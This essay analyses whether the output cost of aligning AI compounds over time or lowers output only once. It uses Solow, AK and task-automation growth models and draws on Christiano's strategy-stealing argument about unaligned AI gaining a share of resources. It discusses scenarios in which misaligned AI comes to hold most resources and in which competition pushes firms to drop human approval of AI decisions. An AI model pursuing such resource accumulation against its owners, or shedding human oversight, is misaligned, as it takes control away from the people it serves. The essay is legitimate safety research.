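# Does an efficiency penalty on aligned AI compound, or does it lower output only once?

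## The question, and the growth vocabulary it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what the people responsible for it want. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center, told Daniel Filan in an interview that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. His usual example of a misaligned AI is one that wants the long run to contain many paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing. Such an AI may be extremely competent, and then, Christiano says, the future becomes some compromise between paperclips and flourishing, possibly one very unfavourable to humans.

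An aligned AI usually produces less for its owners than an unaligned one would on the same machines, because it may run more slowly, wait for a human to approve its decisions, or turn down profitable work that its owners would object to. If the shortfall is a steady 10%, the owners might end up poorer than their rivals by a fixed fraction, which they could probably tolerate. Or they might fall a little further behind every year, until the rivals own nearly everything. Standard growth models can produce either outcome, so we can't tell which to expect from the size of the penalty alone.

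### Why a majority might keep its share

The worry is clearest when set against an argument that whoever holds most of the resources is safe. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then get, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's value. The reasoning is that the humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can do whatever the AI does. If the AI buys chip factories and reinvests the profits, each group can do the same and keep the proceeds.

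This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory. The humans use whatever procedure the rival would have used to find its plan, so they don't have to steal the plan or even watch the rival.

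Jessica Taylor supplied the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if the shares depend only on the players' actions, not on who the players are. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, for any whole number k above 1, provided it knows how the others choose their actions. The coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and each group independently picks its actions the way the opposition does. By symmetry, every group expects the same share as the opposition, so the opposition expects at most 1/k. Christiano's 99 to 1 is the case where k = 100.

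An efficiency penalty removes the symmetry. If an aligned group and an unaligned AI start with equal resources and make identical moves, but the aligned group gets 10% less, then the shares depend on who is playing and Taylor's theorem no longer applies. In her game, everyone also acts only once before the prize is divided, so we can't use it to work out what happens to a 10% handicap when the players reinvest their winnings for a century. We need a theory of growth for that.

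Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he calls it a good enough approximation to reason with. He lists eleven ways it could fail, some of which have little to do with efficiency. For example, a minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, a threat the majority has no use for. The first item on his list is the extreme case of a penalty, in which people can build smart AI but cannot align it at all. A 10% penalty is far from that extreme, and whether it is harmless depends on its effect over time.

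### The penalty and its two sources

The efficiency penalty, written τ, is the fraction of output lost because an AI is aligned. If an unaligned AI would produce Y from a given stock of resources, an aligned one produces (1 − τ)Y from the same stock. At τ = 0 nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, and at τ = 1 the aligned version produces nothing. The safety literature calls the penalty the alignment tax, though many writers also count extra development time as part of that tax. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) applies it to capabilities that language models lose in alignment training, for instance when the original model beats its aligned version on reasoning tests. A gap in test scores would have to be converted into lost output to give a value of τ.

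In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two sources of the penalty. One is the difficulty of pointing an AI at what is good. Goodness is harder to measure than clicks, so a developer who wants an AI to optimise for goodness has a harder engineering job and may get a weaker system. The other is the content of the values. If an AI's owners value not lying or cheating, even an AI that serves their values perfectly will pass up some moves that a paperclip maximiser would make.

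Carlsmith's most extreme case is what he calls a locust-like value system, one that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser and a benevolent rival can behave identically until the last step, when one makes paperclips and the other makes something better. But a locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something will refuse to copy this, because they would lose what they wanted it for. Carlsmith says he does not know whether the physics of space travel would reward such behaviour.

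How long a penalty is likely to last depends partly on its source. Better alignment research could shrink the part that comes from technical difficulty, perhaps to nothing. It cannot shrink the part that comes from the values, because an AI that dropped the rule against cheating would no longer be serving the same people. A constant τ that persists for centuries is more plausible when it comes from the values, although the size of the loss would still depend on how often cheating gives an advantage.

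### A disputed "one-time advantage"

The discussion of Christiano's essay has already raised the question of whether this sort of handicap compounds, though in connection with saving. People care about many things besides the far future. Christiano wrote that if an unaligned AI spends all its resources on long-run influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, it would not be too surprising for the AI to end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. (If the AI starts with 1% of the resources, its share of the spending is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%.) He thought this may give unaligned AI "a one-time advantage" without changing the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing, and that a majority might undo even that advantage, for example by taxing savers.

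Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the comments, quoted that sentence and called it "too glib". Dai argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term much more weight all along. In that case even a one-time advantage could mean losing "much of the potential value of the universe", and Dai was not sure that the advantage would be one-time. Christiano did not dispute the size of the potential loss in his reply. He said he was worried about people who neglect the long-term future and about AI giving them new ways to damage it, such as handing resources over to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. In another comment Dai suggested that the advantage might recur because human preferences may be inconsistent over time. For example, someone who plans every January to start saving the next January loses another year of saving each time.

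Dai is right that a one-time loss need not be small. In Christiano's own example, humans lose about eight percentage points of the future in a single step. But the limit of a one-time loss can be calculated in advance, while a recurring loss can take almost everything even if it is small each year. Which kind of loss a penalty causes depends on how wealth accumulates.

### Capital, saving and depreciation

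Output, Y, is everything an economy or a group produces in a year. Capital, K, is anything productive that can itself be produced, such as machines, chips, robots and buildings. Each year the owners consume part of their output and put the rest into new capital, and the fraction they put in is the saving rate, s. Meanwhile a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out or becomes obsolete, which is depreciation. So the change in capital over a year is

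ΔK = sY − δK

Suppose an unaligned AI's owner has capital of 300 and annual output of 100, saves 25% of output, and loses 5% of capital to depreciation each year. The owner saves 25 and loses 15, so capital grows by 10, or 3.3%. An aligned competitor with the same capital and a 10% efficiency penalty produces 90 and saves 22.5, but still loses 15, because depreciation depends on capital rather than output. Its capital grows by 7.5, or 2.5%, so a 10% loss of output cuts the year's net addition to capital by 25%.

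In his influential paper *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), Robert Lucas instead measures output after depreciation, so all output that people don't consume adds to capital, and the equation needs no separate depreciation term. Saving rates look lower on this definition. Lucas puts the American rate at about 10% for 1909 to 1957, and the unaligned owner above, who adds 10 to capital out of the 85 left after depreciation, would have a saving rate of about 12%.

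After one year, then, the aligned owner has less capital than the rival as well as a less productive AI. The effect on later output depends on how much the missing capital would have produced. That amount is determined by the relation between capital and output, which is separate from the accumulation equation and is where the growth models mainly differ.

### Level effects and growth effects

Lucas calls the two possible outcomes level effects and growth effects, which are the standard terms. He compares economies on balanced growth paths, along which output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate. A level effect leaves output a fixed fraction higher or lower than it would have been, and its growth rate returns to what it was. A growth effect changes the growth rate itself, so the gap from the original path widens every year.

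A one-time change in the level of output and a lasting change in its growth rate are easy to confuse over short periods. Lucas gives the example of an inefficiency that lowers an economy's output by 5%, which he considers enormous. If removing it takes ten years to have its full effect, the economy grows about half a percentage point faster per year for those ten years. An observer in the middle of the decade would see faster growth but would be wrong to expect it to continue beyond the decade.

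The table shows two sides that start with equal output. In the level-effect case, the aligned side falls 15% behind during the first decade and stays 15% behind. In the growth-effect case, the ratio of the rival's output to the aligned side's rises by 1.5% a year.

| Years | Level effect: aligned output as % of rival's | Level effect: aligned share of the total | Growth effect: aligned output as % of rival's | Growth effect: aligned share of the total |
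|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 46% | 86% | 46% |
| 50 | 85% | 46% | 48% | 32% |
| 100 | 85% | 46% | 23% | 18% |
| 200 | 85% | 46% | 5% | 5% |

At ten years the growth effect still looks slightly smaller than the level effect, but it becomes the larger of the two during the eleventh year. An investor with a decade of data on two competing firms could not tell which effect applied. An AI economy also may not follow the pattern of the last century. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation of production would break the Kaldor facts, the regularities, such as a steady growth rate and a steady labour share of income, that have long described the richest economies.

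### Why shares matter more than wealth

The table reports each side's output relative to the other's, which is the quantity the strategy-stealing assumption concerns. Taylor's payoffs are shares by construction. Christiano has a more substantive reason for comparing the sides. He thinks present decisions hardly affect which outcomes are possible in the very long run, since that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Extinction aside, decisions in his view instead affect how much weight each set of preferences gets when the powerful parties settle what to do with those stars, which depends on how much each party controls compared with the others.

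The aligned side can grow richer while its share of total wealth falls. Suppose it grows at 2% a year and its rival at about 3.5%. After a century the aligned side is seven times richer than when it started, but its share has fallen from half to 18%. People who care only about their own standard of living may find that acceptable, while anyone who hoped that human values would shape half of the future has lost most of what they hoped for.

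Christiano started from 99 to 1, though, and a majority that large changes the results considerably. A level effect of 15% lowers the human share from 99% to 98.8%. The growth effect of 1.5% a year lowers it to 83% after 200 years and to one half after about 309, and it keeps falling after that.

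## Why diminishing returns to capital turn the penalty into a one-time loss

An aligned owner that accumulates less capital loses output, but the growth model economists usually start from implies that this loss levels off rather than growing indefinitely.

Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) responded to an earlier theory by Harrod and Domar, in which production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. Such an economy grows steadily only if its saving rate happens to match the growth of its workforce, and otherwise falls into unemployment or inflation. Solow let firms substitute capital for labour, and his model economy approaches steady growth from any starting stock of capital. Diminishing returns to capital cause this convergence and also limit the damage from an efficiency penalty.

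To apply the model to alignment, treat the aligned side and the unaligned side as two closed economies. Each has its own workers and invests its own savings at home, and neither one lends or hires across the border. Output in the unaligned economy is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is the number of workers, which stays constant here. The aligned economy has the same technology and the same number of workers, but it gets only (1 − τ) times as much output from them. The capital exponent α is the percentage rise in output when capital rises by 1%. Trammell and Korinek put capital's share of income in the developed world at roughly 1/3, so 1/3 is the usual value for α. An economy with that exponent raises its output by only 26% when it doubles its capital, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines.

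### The steady state

Dividing the accumulation equation, ΔK = sY − δK, by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

The running example keeps the earlier saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5% a year, and adds trend growth of 2% a year. Suppose an economy's capital is worth only two years of output. Then output per unit of capital (Y/K) is 0.5, and capital grows at 12.5% − 5% = 7.5% a year. Output grows more slowly than that, so the ratio of capital to output rises. Each unit of capital then yields less output to save from, and capital growth slows. If capital is instead worth five years of output, savings only just cover depreciation. Capital stands still while better technology raises output, so the ratio falls.

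Between these two cases there is a ratio at which capital grows at exactly the trend rate g. There s × (Y/K) equals g + δ, or

K/Y = s/(g + δ) = 0.25/0.07 ≈ 3.6

Once an economy reaches this ratio, it stays there, with capital and output both growing at 2% a year. This is called its steady state, or balanced growth path. The owner in the earlier example, with capital of 300 and output of 100, was below the ratio, which is why its capital grew at 3.3%. Solow's equations omit δ because he measured output after depreciation, as Lucas later did. *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (Mankiw, Romer and Weil, 1992) includes it as a separate term, as here.

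The trend itself comes from technology. If A rises by 1.33% a year and α is 1/3, output rises by 1.33% directly and by a further third of whatever capital adds. Since capital grows as fast as output in the steady state, the two effects together give 1.33%/(1 − 1/3) = 2%. In general, trend growth is the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. (Solow's article has output growing more slowly than capital at this point. That must be a slip, because his own saving equation does not allow capital to grow at a constant rate unless output keeps pace.)

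Neither the saving rate nor the level of A affects this trend. *The Solow model*, a chapter in a doctoral textbook on macroeconomics, calls it surprising that a higher saving rate raises only the level of income and leaves long-run growth per person unchanged. A constant penalty likewise lowers the level of technology but not its growth rate, because it multiplies A by 0.9 in every year.

Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee a steady state. Solow gave an example of an economy in which each unit of capital adds less output than the one before, yet productivity and saving are so high that capital per worker rises without limit. This can happen if the output from an extra unit of capital levels off at a high enough floor. Without technical progress, the textbook's condition for a steady state is that this extra output must eventually fall below δ/s, which is 0.2 in the running example.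 The Cobb–Douglas function (the formula above) satisfies the condition whenever α is below 1, because the extra output then falls towards zero as capital grows. An economy whose machines could do all of its workers' jobs might not satisfy it, and a penalty there could lower growth permanently, as it does under constant returns.

### How large the loss becomes

The two sides have the same saving rate, depreciation and trend growth, so in the steady state they have the same ratio of capital to output. If the aligned side's output ends up at some fraction x of its rival's, its capital must end up at the same fraction x. Putting both facts into the production function gives

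x = (1 − τ) × x^α, and therefore x = (1 − τ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 1/3 and τ = 10%, x is 0.9^1.5, or 0.854. The aligned side loses 10% of its output at once and ends up 14.6% behind its rival.

Suppose both sides begin in the steady state with capital of 357 and output of 100, and one of them switches to aligned AI. Growth in the aligned side's capital slows from 2% a year to 1.3%, so its capital falls below its rival's. By the time it has 10% less capital, its output is 13.1% lower, because the missing capital lowers output by roughly another 3% on top of the 10% penalty. Output that is 13.1% lower eventually leaves the aligned side with 13.1% less capital, which brings the output loss to 14.1%, and the next round brings it to 14.4%. Each round adds about a third of what the previous one added, since α is 1/3, and the total never exceeds 14.6%.

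If α were 1, each round would add as much loss as the one before, and the total would grow without limit. With any smaller α the total is finite, and after the adjustment both sides grow at 2% a year again.

Solow showed that a proportional income tax at rate t lowers the effective saving rate from s to s(1 − t) if the state consumes the proceeds. An efficiency penalty affects investment in the same way. If a 10% penalty cuts output from 100 to 90, an owner who saves a quarter of it invests as much as one who saves 22.5% of 100. In the lecture slides *The Solow Model*, Whelan (2014) makes the general point that a one-off change in technology affects investment just as a one-off change in the saving rate does. The penalty is worse than the tax, though, because the state consumes the tax revenue, while nobody receives the output that an aligned AI fails to produce.

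### Saving gaps and single losses

The same reasoning covers two sides that are equally productive but save at different rates. Their ratios of capital to output now differ in proportion to their saving rates. If s_a is the aligned side's saving rate and s_u is the unaligned side's, the output ratio x satisfies x = (x × s_a/s_u)^α, so

x = (s_a/s_u)^(α/(1−α))

If the aligned side saves 20% of its income and its rival saves 25%, the aligned side's output ends up at 89% of the rival's when α is 1/3. Mankiw and colleagues express the same result as an elasticity of about 0.5, so raising the saving rate by 1% (say, from 25% to 25.25%) raises steady-state income by about 0.5%.

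Christiano and Dai disagree about whether a thrifty unaligned AI gains only a "one-time advantage". In this model it does, as Christiano guessed. But if humans saved at a tenth of the AI's rate, their output per worker would settle at 32% of the AI's. Their capital per worker would settle at 3%, because they would have both less output per worker and less capital per unit of output. Dai's complaint was partly about the size of the loss, and the model doesn't resolve it.

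Unlike both of these, a single loss of capital has no lasting effect. Suppose a fire destroys half of the aligned side's capital, and the two sides are otherwise identical. Its output drops to 79% of its rival's. But with less capital per worker, each remaining machine produces more than before. Depreciation has halved while savings have fallen by only a fifth, so the aligned side's capital grows much faster than 2%. After 15 years its output is back to 90% of the rival's, and after 30 years to 95%. By the same argument, a rival that starts with more chips and factories will not keep its lead unless something continues to favour it.

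The output gap also closes if the penalty ends. If a 10% penalty has left the aligned side the full 14.6% behind, and researchers then find a way to align AI without any loss of efficiency, the aligned side's output immediately jumps to 95% of the rival's. The remaining 5% gap closes as the owners rebuild their capital. So under diminishing returns, solving the technical part of the alignment problem late is not a disaster, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

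Solow's own article contains one exception to this recovery. He drew a production curve that crosses, at three points, the line showing what is needed to keep capital per worker constant. The economy then has two stable steady states with an unstable one between them. If it loses enough capital to drop below the unstable point, it settles at the lower steady state and stays there. According to the textbook, this "poverty trap" could arise where large infrastructure, such as a transport network, gives capital increasing returns over some range, but the literature on growth and development does not seem to have found increasing returns large enough to produce one.

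### How long the adjustment takes

To find the speed, follow the ratio of capital to output. Its growth rate is the growth of capital minus the growth of output. Output grows by the growth of technology, which is (1 − α)g, plus α times the growth of capital. Subtracting leaves

growth of K/Y = (1 − α) × (growth of capital − g) = (1 − α) × (s × Y/K − δ − g)

and multiplying through by K/Y gives

yearly change in K/Y = (1 − α)(g + δ) × (steady-state K/Y − current K/Y)

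So each year the economy closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, equal to (1 − α) times the sum of trend growth and depreciation. In the running example, this fraction is 2/3 × 7%, or about 4.7%. The gap's half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by this fraction, or about 15 years.

Mankiw and colleagues use 6% for the sum of depreciation, technical progress and population growth, which means the gap closes at 4% a year, with a half-life of about seventeen years. *The Solow model* gives 4.9% from slightly different figures. It also explains why the saving rate is not in the formula. An economy that saves more turns more of each extra unit of output into new capital, which makes a gap more persistent. But it also has more capital in the steady state, so a further unit of capital adds less output. With a Cobb–Douglas function the two effects cancel exactly.

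A large α makes the final loss bigger, because each round of lost capital reduces output more. It also slows the adjustment, because returns to capital diminish so gradually that the rival's extra capital keeps adding to its output. The table shows results for a 10% penalty, with both sides starting in the steady state and trend growth constant at 2%.

| Capital exponent α | Half-life of the adjustment | Aligned output as % of rival's after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the end |
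|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 15 years | 88% | 86% | 85% | 85.4% |
| 0.9 | 99 years | 85% | 69% | 57% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 990 years | 84% | 64% | 46% | 0.003% |

All three rows describe level effects, but in the bottom row the ratio settles at 0.00003, which is almost a total loss. Even Christiano's majority does not help much in that case. If the aligned side has 99 times as many workers as its rival, its final share of output is 98.8% when α is 1/3 and 97% when α is 0.9, but only about 0.3% when α is 0.99.

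In the bottom row, too, the penalty looks like a growth effect for more than a century. At first the aligned side's output grows about 0.69 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival's, and a century later the shortfall is still 0.65 points. A permanent shortfall of 0.7 points would leave the aligned side at 45% of its rival's output after a hundred years, compared with 46% in the table. Whether the loss is one-time or compounding would therefore matter little for a decision about the next hundred years, and someone who cares about the next ten thousand would find both outcomes disastrous.

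How plausible the lower rows are depends on what counts as capital, and α could be above 1/3 even without AI. Mankiw and colleagues extend Solow's model to include human capital, meaning skills that people acquire by spending part of their income on education. Skills accumulate much as machines do, so a poorer economy also ends up with fewer of them. If machines and skills each have an exponent of 1/3, the combined exponent is 2/3, and a 10% penalty eventually lowers output by 27%. The transition has a half-life of about 30 years.

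Full automation could push the exponent much higher. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can do all the work but production still needs land or another natural resource in fixed supply. They point out that this is the Solow model with land in place of labour. If land earns 5% of income, capital's share rises to 95%, and a 10% penalty eventually leaves the aligned side with 12% of its rival's output.

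The half-life in that case depends on trend growth. At 2% a year, it would be about 200 years. But trend growth is the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α, so holding it at 2% requires slower technology growth the higher α is. If technology instead keeps improving at the 1.33% a year of the running example, trend growth in the automated economy is about 27% a year and the half-life falls to 44 years. The final loss is 88% either way, because the formula for it does not include trend growth.

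### What the result depends on

For the loss to happen only once, both sides' technology must improve at the same rate. The aligned side's technology can be 10% less effective than its rival's every year, as long as it improves at the same pace. Mankiw and colleagues assume equal progress across countries because it mostly reflects the advance of knowledge, which does not belong to any one country. The Solow model does not justify this assumption, because it takes technology as given. McQuinn and Whelan argue in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross-Country Growth Dynamics* that this is why Solow's article made no predictions about differences in growth between countries, and that such predictions require an added assumption about technology.

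For AI, the assumption that technical progress is equally fast on both sides seems reasonable if both read the same research and can buy the same chips. It is doubtful if the unaligned side keeps its discoveries secret, or if the restrictions that make an AI safe also make it a slower researcher. A penalty on technical progress would lower the aligned side's trend growth.

Each side must also own a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot multiply. In Solow's model this is labour, and he explicitly assumed that there was no scarce land. The fixed factor stops the unaligned side from pulling further and further ahead. However fast that side reinvests its larger profits, it has to spread the new machines over the same workers, so the return on each machine falls until the side's savings are just enough to keep capital growing at the trend rate. The aligned side's workers cannot leave,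 and when α is 1/3 they earn two-thirds of its output, however little capital it has.

Two countries with closed borders might fit this description, but two AI companies that recruit in the same city and buy electricity from the same grid do not. Neither company owns the workers or the power, so the one with better returns can bid them away from the other. An owner of capital with no fixed factor does not have the protection that closed borders give.

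## Why constant returns make the same penalty compound

In the Solow model, the unaligned side's lead stops growing because its extra machines share the same workers. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, compares this to handing out hammers, where a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. A robot doesn't need a worker to operate it, so the thousandth robot can be as useful as the first. If machines can do all the work and nothing else is scarce, doubling the machines doubles output, and the capital exponent α equals 1.

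### The AK model

With α equal to 1, the production function shrinks to

Y = AK

which gives the AK model its name. A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. When machines and output are the same good, Trammell and Korinek point out, A is simply the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. I.e., if A is 0.6, a hundred robots that did nothing else could build sixty more robots.

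Putting Y = AK into the accumulation equation, ΔK = sY − δK, and dividing by K gives

growth of capital = sA − δ

The growth rate does not depend on K. In the Solow model, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, which slows growth to its trend rate. Here output per unit of capital stays at A, so growth does not slow, even without technical progress. The Solow model's adjustment formula gives the same result. Each year an economy closes a fraction (1 − α)(g + δ) of the gap to its steady state, and that fraction is zero when α is 1.

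With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, the unaligned side grows at 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 10% a year. The aligned side produces 0.54 units of output per unit of capital instead of 0.6, so it grows at 0.25 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 8.5%.

The penalty removes 10% of output but 15% of the growth rate, because depreciation does not fall with output. In general, it removes a fraction τ(g + δ)/g of the growth rate, where g is the rival's growth rate. If A were only 0.3, the rival would grow at 2.5% and the aligned side at 1.75%, which is 30% slower.

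Shares, however, depend on the percentage-point gap between growth rates, τsA, which is 1.5 points a year when A is 0.6 and 0.75 when A is 0.3. So the aligned side loses share faster in the faster-growing economy, even though it loses a smaller fraction of its growth.

The result also holds if households choose how much to save instead of saving at a fixed rate, as in Rebelo (1990), *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*. Their consumption then grows at the net return on capital minus their rate of impatience, divided by a number that measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. If the net return is 55% (60% minus 5% depreciation), impatience is 5% and the divisor is 5, the unaligned side grows at 10%. The penalty lowers the net return to 49%, so the aligned side grows at 8.8%. The gap in growth rates is a little smaller than before, but it is still permanent.

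### What happens to the shares

If both sides start with equal capital, the ratio of the aligned side's capital to its rival's after t years is

e^(−τsAt) = e^(−0.015t)

After 100 years the ratio is 0.22, so the aligned side has 18% of all capital. After 200 years it has 5%. Its share of output is slightly lower (17% after 100 years) because each unit of its capital produces less.

A side that starts with 99% of the capital still has 96% after a century and 83% after two. Its rival catches up after ln(99)/0.015, or about 306 years. (The earlier figure of 309 years assumed yearly rather than continuous compounding.) By year 400 the first side has only 20%. Most of the loss comes late, when the two sides are close to equal.

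In the AK model, a side that loses capital never catches up with an otherwise identical rival. If a fire destroys half of the aligned side's capital, both sides still grow at 10%, so the aligned side always has half as much as its rival. After the same fire in the Solow model, its output was back to 90% of its rival's within 15 years. Trammell expects that once capital can replace labour, countries' incomes per person would similarly stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. He adds that a family that splurges its fortune in such a world could essentially never win it back.

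Under constant returns, even a temporary penalty has a permanent effect. If researchers find a way to align AI without any loss of efficiency after 50 years, the aligned side will have 47% of its rival's capital. Both sides will then grow at 10%, so the aligned side will stay at 47%. A late solution to the technical part of the alignment problem undoes nearly all of the damage under diminishing returns, but only prevents further damage under constant returns. Each year of delay then permanently lowers the aligned side's capital relative to its rival's by about 1.5%.

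Saving more also raises the growth rate, not just the level of output. Rebelo attributes Solow's conclusion that saving affects only the level of income to a model in which growth comes from outside. In the dispute over whether a thrifty unaligned AI gains only a "one-time advantage", the AK model supports Wei Dai's suspicion that the advantage recurs. If the AI saved 25% of its output and humans saved 2.5% of theirs, humans would not save enough to replace the capital they lost to depreciation. Their capital would shrink by 3.5% a year while the AI's grew by 10%, so humans who began with 99% of all capital would hold only half after about 34 years.

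### Capital that only partly replaces labour

An economy can get close to this case while workers are still useful. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. The standard way to study it is a production function in which σ is constant:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. Solow included a function of this family among the examples in his 1956 article, and noted that, unlike Cobb–Douglas, it allows production with only one of the two inputs. Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

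Y/K = [a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital accumulates, L/K falls towards zero. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and Y/K falls towards a^(1/ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term grows without limit and Y/K falls towards zero. Y/K also falls towards zero if σ is exactly 1, the Cobb–Douglas case.

With a floor, the economy eventually behaves like an AK economy whose A is the floor. It can keep growing on capital alone if savings at the floor more than cover depreciation:

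s × a^(1/ρ) > δ

With the running example's saving and depreciation rates, the floor has to exceed 0.2. So an elasticity above 1 is necessary but not sufficient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise place the threshold somewhere between 1 and infinity, depending on the other parameters, and stress that capital need not be a perfect substitute for labour. (A threshold of this kind is also one of the "undiscovered riches" that de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, finds in Solow's article.)

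Take a = 0.4, with no technical progress and a constant number of workers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Floor of Y/K, unaligned | Long-run growth, unaligned | Floor of Y/K, aligned | Long-run growth, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | none | 0.14 | none |
| 2.5 | 0.217 | 0.4% | 0.195 | none |
| 10 | 0.36 | 4.0% | 0.33 | 3.1% |
| Infinite | 0.40 | 5.0% | 0.36 | 4.0% |

In the second row, the penalty pushes the aligned side below the threshold for sustained growth, while its rival stays above it. The aligned side needs an elasticity of at least 2.56 to sustain growth, while its rival needs only 2.32. The aligned side's capital levels off and the rival's grows without limit, so the aligned share goes to zero even though the rival grows by less than half a percent a year. Solow drew a similar pair in one diagram, with one economy whose capital per worker grows without limit and another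 so unproductive that its income per head falls forever.

Technical progress raises the threshold. Trammell and Korinek describe an argument by the economist William Nordhaus in which AI raises the elasticity permanently above 1. Growth then switches from the slower to the faster of two rates: the growth of labour-saving technology and the growth that capital can sustain by itself. Trammell and Korinek leave out depreciation for simplicity. With 5% depreciation included and labour-saving technology improving by 2% a year, the floor has to exceed (2% + 5%)/25% = 0.28 before capital takes over. A rival with a floor of 0.3 grows at 2.5% a year. The aligned side's floor of 0.27 would give 1.75% on capital alone, so it grows at 2% with its technology, half a percentage point a year slower than the rival.

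The condition also treats the whole economy as one saver. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) separates workers' savings from those of people who own capital and AI. It defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which the owners' savings alone cover the investment that further automation needs. More automation can bring an economy closer to this point even if it slightly lowers output, provided it shifts enough income to owners who save. So an aligned side that pays its profits out to people who spend them may miss the threshold for a reason unrelated to its AI's productivity.

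Estimates for past economies mostly put the elasticity below 1, so the argument needs some account of how AI could raise it.

### Automation one task at a time

Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who built on work by Joseph Zeira. In the model, production consists of many tasks that are gross complements, meaning that doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Machines can do a fraction b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. As b rises, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

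If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can't exceed L/(1 − b)², however much capital the economy accumulates. Here L is what the workers would produce unaided, and b is the share of tasks machines can do. The ceiling is 4 times unaided output when machines can do half of the tasks, 100 times when they can do 90%, and 10,000 times when they can do 99%.

Below full automation, this is a Solow economy in which automation has the same effect as better technology for workers. If machines learn to do 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year, and output can grow at that rate indefinitely. A 10% penalty causes a one-time loss in such an economy, even though automation advances every year. This may be why a long history of automation has not produced AK growth.

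When b reaches 1, the ceiling disappears and machines and people become perfect substitutes. They can become perfect substitutes earlier if automation advances faster than investment. Machines may be able to do 95% of tasks, but if there are too few machines, people still do some of those tasks. Adding a machine then replaces some human work, and growth follows the AK model until the shortage ends.

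Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine that has all of them can also do the new tasks that appear as old ones are automated. They accept that new tasks have always appeared, and that a count of today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is.

Automating the last tasks might still take a long time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn each task from data that production generates. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks only slowly. Once capital can accumulate, however, growth eventually becomes even faster than in the AK model, although the tasks are strong complements. Capital and labour need not be gross substitutes at any particular moment on the way.

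The task model also suggests a penalty that a constant τ doesn't capture. Suppose the aligned side requires people to do 1% of tasks, perhaps to approve certain decisions, while its rival automates everything. I assume the same elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and measure capital by the number of workers it could replace.

When capital is 100 times the workforce, the rule does not lower output, since there are still enough people for that 1%. The rule lowers output by about 7% when capital is 1,000 times the workforce, by about half at 10,000 times, and by 91% at 100,000 times. A test early in this process would find almost no penalty. Growiec and Prettner also argue, without giving numbers, that slow human decisions would severely hold back growth and that competition would push firms to drop them.

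### The machines that build machines

So far the penalty has applied to everything the aligned side produces. In Rebelo's two-sector model, where the penalty falls matters as much as its size. One sector uses part of the capital stock to make new capital, and each unit of capital used there yields A new units a year. The other combines the rest of the capital with a fixed factor, such as land, to make consumer goods, with productivity B.

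Suppose a quarter of all capital is used in the first sector, and A is again 0.6. Capital then grows at 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 10% a year, as in the running example, and B does not affect this rate. If a 10% penalty lowers only B, the aligned side consumes 10% less than its rival every year, but its capital keeps pace. If the penalty lowers only A, the aligned side's capital grows at 8.5% a year and falls further behind every year.

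Rebelo derived this result for taxes. A tax on investment works like a lower A and reduces growth, while a permanent tax on consumption works like a lower B and reduces only the level of consumption. A tax on all income, like a uniform efficiency penalty, affects both sectors and so also reduces growth.

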